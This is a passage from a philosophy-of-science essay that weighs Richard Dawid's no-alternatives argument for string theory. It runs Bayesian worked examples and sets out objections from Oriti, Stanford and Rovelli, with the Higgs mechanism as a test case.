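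According to the argument from unexpected explanatory connections, when a theory developed to solve one problem turns out to solve others too, this suggests that few theories are possible. String theory, for example, began as an attempt to describe the strong nuclear force, and physicists later found that it includes gravity. Suppose a field has ten unsolved problems. If thousands of theories are possible, there is no reason to expect a theory designed for one problem to solve the rest. But if only two theories are possible and they solve all ten problems between them, each must solve five on average.

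Each of these arguments has a gap. The new theory may differ from the earlier successful ones in a relevant way. The problems a theory unexpectedly solves may be linked by a deeper principle that many other theories could share.

Dawid argues that the three arguments can fill each other's gaps because they all support the same hypothesis, that few alternatives exist. A good track record makes it less likely that physicists are just bad at finding alternatives, since such physicists would not have produced so many viable theories. The failed search helps identify the relevant earlier theories, those for which physicists had also looked for alternatives and found none.

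The physicist in the earlier example was 80% sure that the problem was too hard, and gave the new theory a probability of 0.11 after the search failed. Suppose she now looks up four earlier theories in her field that also had no known rivals after long searches, and learns that three of them proved viable. Assume that the five problems were either all too hard or all within reach. Each earlier theory had a 0.098 chance of being viable if the problems were too hard, and a 0.74 chance if they were within reach. The record favours "within reach" by a factor of about 126, so she should lower her probability for "too hard" from 80% to 3% before considering the latest search. The failed search then raises the new theory's probability to 0.54.

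In this example, the failed search alone raises the theory's probability only to 0.11, and the track record alone leaves it at 0.098. Together they make the theory more probable than not, so Dawid is right in principle that the arguments can be significant in combination.

The result is fragile, though. If there is a 10% chance that the new problem is unlike the earlier ones, so that the record has no bearing on it, the final probability falls from 0.54 to 0.33. If the chance is 50%, it falls to 0.15. The result also depends on which earlier theories are included. Adding one that lacked rivals and failed would lower the final probability from 0.54 to 0.35.

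In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti (2017), a physicist who works on quantum gravity, stresses this last problem. Oriti thinks it sensible to check whether a way of judging theories has worked before. But a historian would have to show how often the method failed as well as how often it succeeded, and that it was the main reason scientists supported those theories. It is also hard to say which earlier theories belong to the same tradition as a new one, since most new theories develop some successful predecessor.

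In the example, the track record is evidence about whether physicists tend to overlook alternatives, which the success of a single theory can hardly settle. The record therefore adds something, even though a theory that builds on the standard model already gets credit for the standard model's successful predictions. The further objection that the record counts those predictions twice is still a fair warning against using it simply as a record of success.

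### Alternatives nobody has thought of

History also contains evidence against the no-alternatives argument. Oriti draws on the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who found that scientists in almost every field have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fitted the evidence well. Later scientists came up with radically different theories that the same evidence supported equally well. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived alternatives too. If he is right, we should expect a search to fail even when many alternatives exist, and the figure for the physicist in the first example is closer to 0.109 than to 0.74.

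One could reply that modern scientific communities are larger and better at exploring alternatives than earlier ones. Oriti doubts this because professional careers, competition for funding and very large projects encourage scientists to be cautious. Physicists also tend to converge on one approach, especially when few experiments divide them.

Dawid's restriction to viability offers a better reply, since he counts only alternatives that experiments within a given regime could distinguish from the theory. General relativity was an unconceived alternative to Newton's mechanics for more than two centuries, but it gave nobody a reason to distrust Newton's predictions about cannonballs. The history Stanford cites is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that a theory is true than against the claim that it is viable in a modest regime. This reply helps string theorists less, because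 nobody has run experiments at the energies where their theory should make distinctive predictions.

Dawid also argues that everyone who trusts a scientific theory already makes some judgement about unconceived alternatives. If countless unknown theories fitted all the existing data but predicted different results for the next experiment, there would be no reason to expect the known theory's prediction to be correct. The existing data can't rule those theories out, because by assumption they fit it. A physicist who expects the standard model to hold at a slightly higher energy must therefore believe that it has few serious alternatives there.

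This shows that judgements about unconceived alternatives are not unique to string theory and that nobody can reject them all, but not that they are equally well founded everywhere. The standard model has made a long series of successful predictions, any of which could have failed if a different theory had been right. String theory has no comparable record.

### The Higgs mechanism

The Higgs mechanism is Dawid's best example of success. Physicists needed to explain how elementary particles could have mass without violating the symmetries that their theories of the forces relied on. In the 1960s, several of them proposed that a field fills all of space and gives the particles mass. According to Dawid and colleagues, particle physicists were convinced from the 1980s that nothing else could account for the data. They trusted the mechanism almost unanimously for decades before the Large Hadron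 Collider produced a Higgs particle in 2012.

Physicists were confident in the general principle. Nobody claimed to know whether there was one Higgs field or several, or whether the particle was elementary or made of smaller parts. King similarly distinguishes between confirming that a Higgs particle exists and confirming a particular model of it, a question physicists took up after the discovery. The broader a hypothesis is, the fewer alternatives it has, so a no-alternatives argument works best for broad hypotheses, but these predict less. The argument gave physicists good reason to expect some kind of Higgs particle but little idea of which kind.

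The case shows that physicists can be highly confident of something before observing it, and be right, but it is weaker evidence that the lack of alternatives justified their confidence. The mechanism was part of the standard model, which had passed many other tests, some of which depended on the mechanism, so it is hard to tell how much of the physicists' trust came from these ordinary successes.

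One success is also a short track record, and the same collider did not find the particles that supersymmetry predicted. Supersymmetry had more competitors than the Higgs mechanism did, so a defender of the argument could exclude it from the record. But she would need a rule for excluding it that doesn't depend on knowing how the experiments turned out.

### String theory

Rovelli disputes the premise that string theory has no known alternatives. He points to loop quantum gravity, whose supporters also call it the only game in town. Each group is right given its own assumptions about what a good theory must do. String theorists want to unify gravity with the other forces. Loop quantum gravity is intended only as a quantum theory of gravity, so it isn't a rival if unification is required. Rovelli concludes that any theory, right or wrong, has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and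 that those assumptions may be false.

Oriti goes further and says that a community never literally comes up with only one idea. In his view, scientists who reach a "no alternatives" verdict before any experiment have either defined the problem so that only one theory qualifies or set aside competing ideas as undeveloped or unpromising. He considers the second approach unfair to young theories, because a programme that has had thousands of researchers for decades will be more developed than one with a handful.

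Dawid could accept much of this and still claim that no equally satisfactory alternative exists. But calling the alternatives less satisfactory means that physicists have already judged them, and Oriti's strongest objection is that the no-alternatives argument is then merely their verdict restated. If physicists reject a rival because it doesn't unify the forces, they have already counted unification in string theory's favour and can't count it again by citing the absence of rivals that unify the forces. The failed search is additional evidence only to the extent that physicists tried to construct a unified alternative and couldn't.

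Another of his objections is less persuasive. When scientists first explain a new phenomenon, their theory has no known alternatives, and Oriti thinks it absurd that the argument would count this in the theory's favour. He finds it equally absurd that the theory should become less credible as soon as someone proposes a rival, before anyone has tested either. But if nobody has looked for alternatives yet, we would expect to know of none however many exist, so not knowing of any has a Bayes factor of about 1. And finding a serious rival should lower confidence in the original theory. In the first example, it would rule out "no alternatives", and viability would fall from 0.098 to 0.05.

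But even if physicists agreed that string theory has no serious alternatives as a unified theory, they would still need a reason to think they would have found one if it existed. Dawid admits that the track record is hard to apply here, because string theory is much harder and less well understood than the standard model, and physicists may be worse at judging what else is possible. This is the situation in which a 50% doubt about the record lowered the result from 0.54 to 0.15. He therefore thinks string theory needs all three arguments. Its unexpected explanatory connections suggest that physicists understand the subject well enough for the record to be relevant.

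That seems too optimistic. A community could be excellent at working out a theory's consequences, and so at discovering that it solves further problems, but poor at inventing rival theories. Oriti adds that the connections count only once the theory has explained something. He is unimpressed, for instance, by string theory's beautiful applications in mathematics, unless one has already agreed that it is a good explanation of gravity and the other forces. To find out whether a deeper principle is responsible for the connections, physicists would have to develop other theories that share the principle and see whether they explain as much.

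Dawid himself rejects the philosopher Dean Rickles's suggestion that a theory's usefulness to mathematicians makes it more likely to be viable. He sees no hypothesis that would both explain the usefulness and favour the theory. Even if a complex world requires mathematically rich theories, a theory of a world more complex than ours might be richer still.

Rovelli also thinks that string theorists ignore evidence against their theory. They hoped to calculate the properties of the known particles from first principles and haven't done so. At various times they predicted that the collider at CERN would produce partner particles and tiny black holes, and that gravity would depart from Newton's law at distances below a millimetre. Experimenters found none of these. Rovelli argues that each failure must lower the theory's probability, and that the absence of partner particles lowers it "dramatically".

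He is right about the direction, but the size of the drop in probability needs a separate argument, just as the size of a rise does. If string theory gave tiny black holes at CERN only a 5% chance, and they were impossible otherwise, not finding them has a Bayes factor of 0.95, which is plain disconfirmation and nearly worthless as evidence. Similarly, the missing partner particles count heavily against string theory, or against supersymmetry itself, only if the theory had made them very likely at the collider's energies.

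The same demand applies to string theory's supporters. Rovelli quotes the string theorist Joseph Polchinski, who put the probability that the theory is correct at 98.5%. Raising a prior of 10% to that level would take combined evidence with a Bayes factor of about 590. In the model, physicists would have to be almost certain both that their requirements are right and that they would have found any alternative. Dawid claims much less. He reports that many experts on string theory consider the non-empirical evidence significant but not conclusive, and that others doubt even its significance.

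Oriti worries about the effect of such judgements on research. If physicists take the lack of alternatives as support for the leading theory, they may put even less effort into finding alternatives, which would further strengthen the consensus. He recommends that scientists instead develop as many rivals as possible, especially when experiments are scarce. Dawid replies that his account is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes rather than suppress them. The two positions are closer than they seem, because in the model a failed search supports a theory only if the search would probably have succeeded had there been an alternative to find. String theorists who rely on the argument therefore have their own reason to want other physicists to work on rivals.
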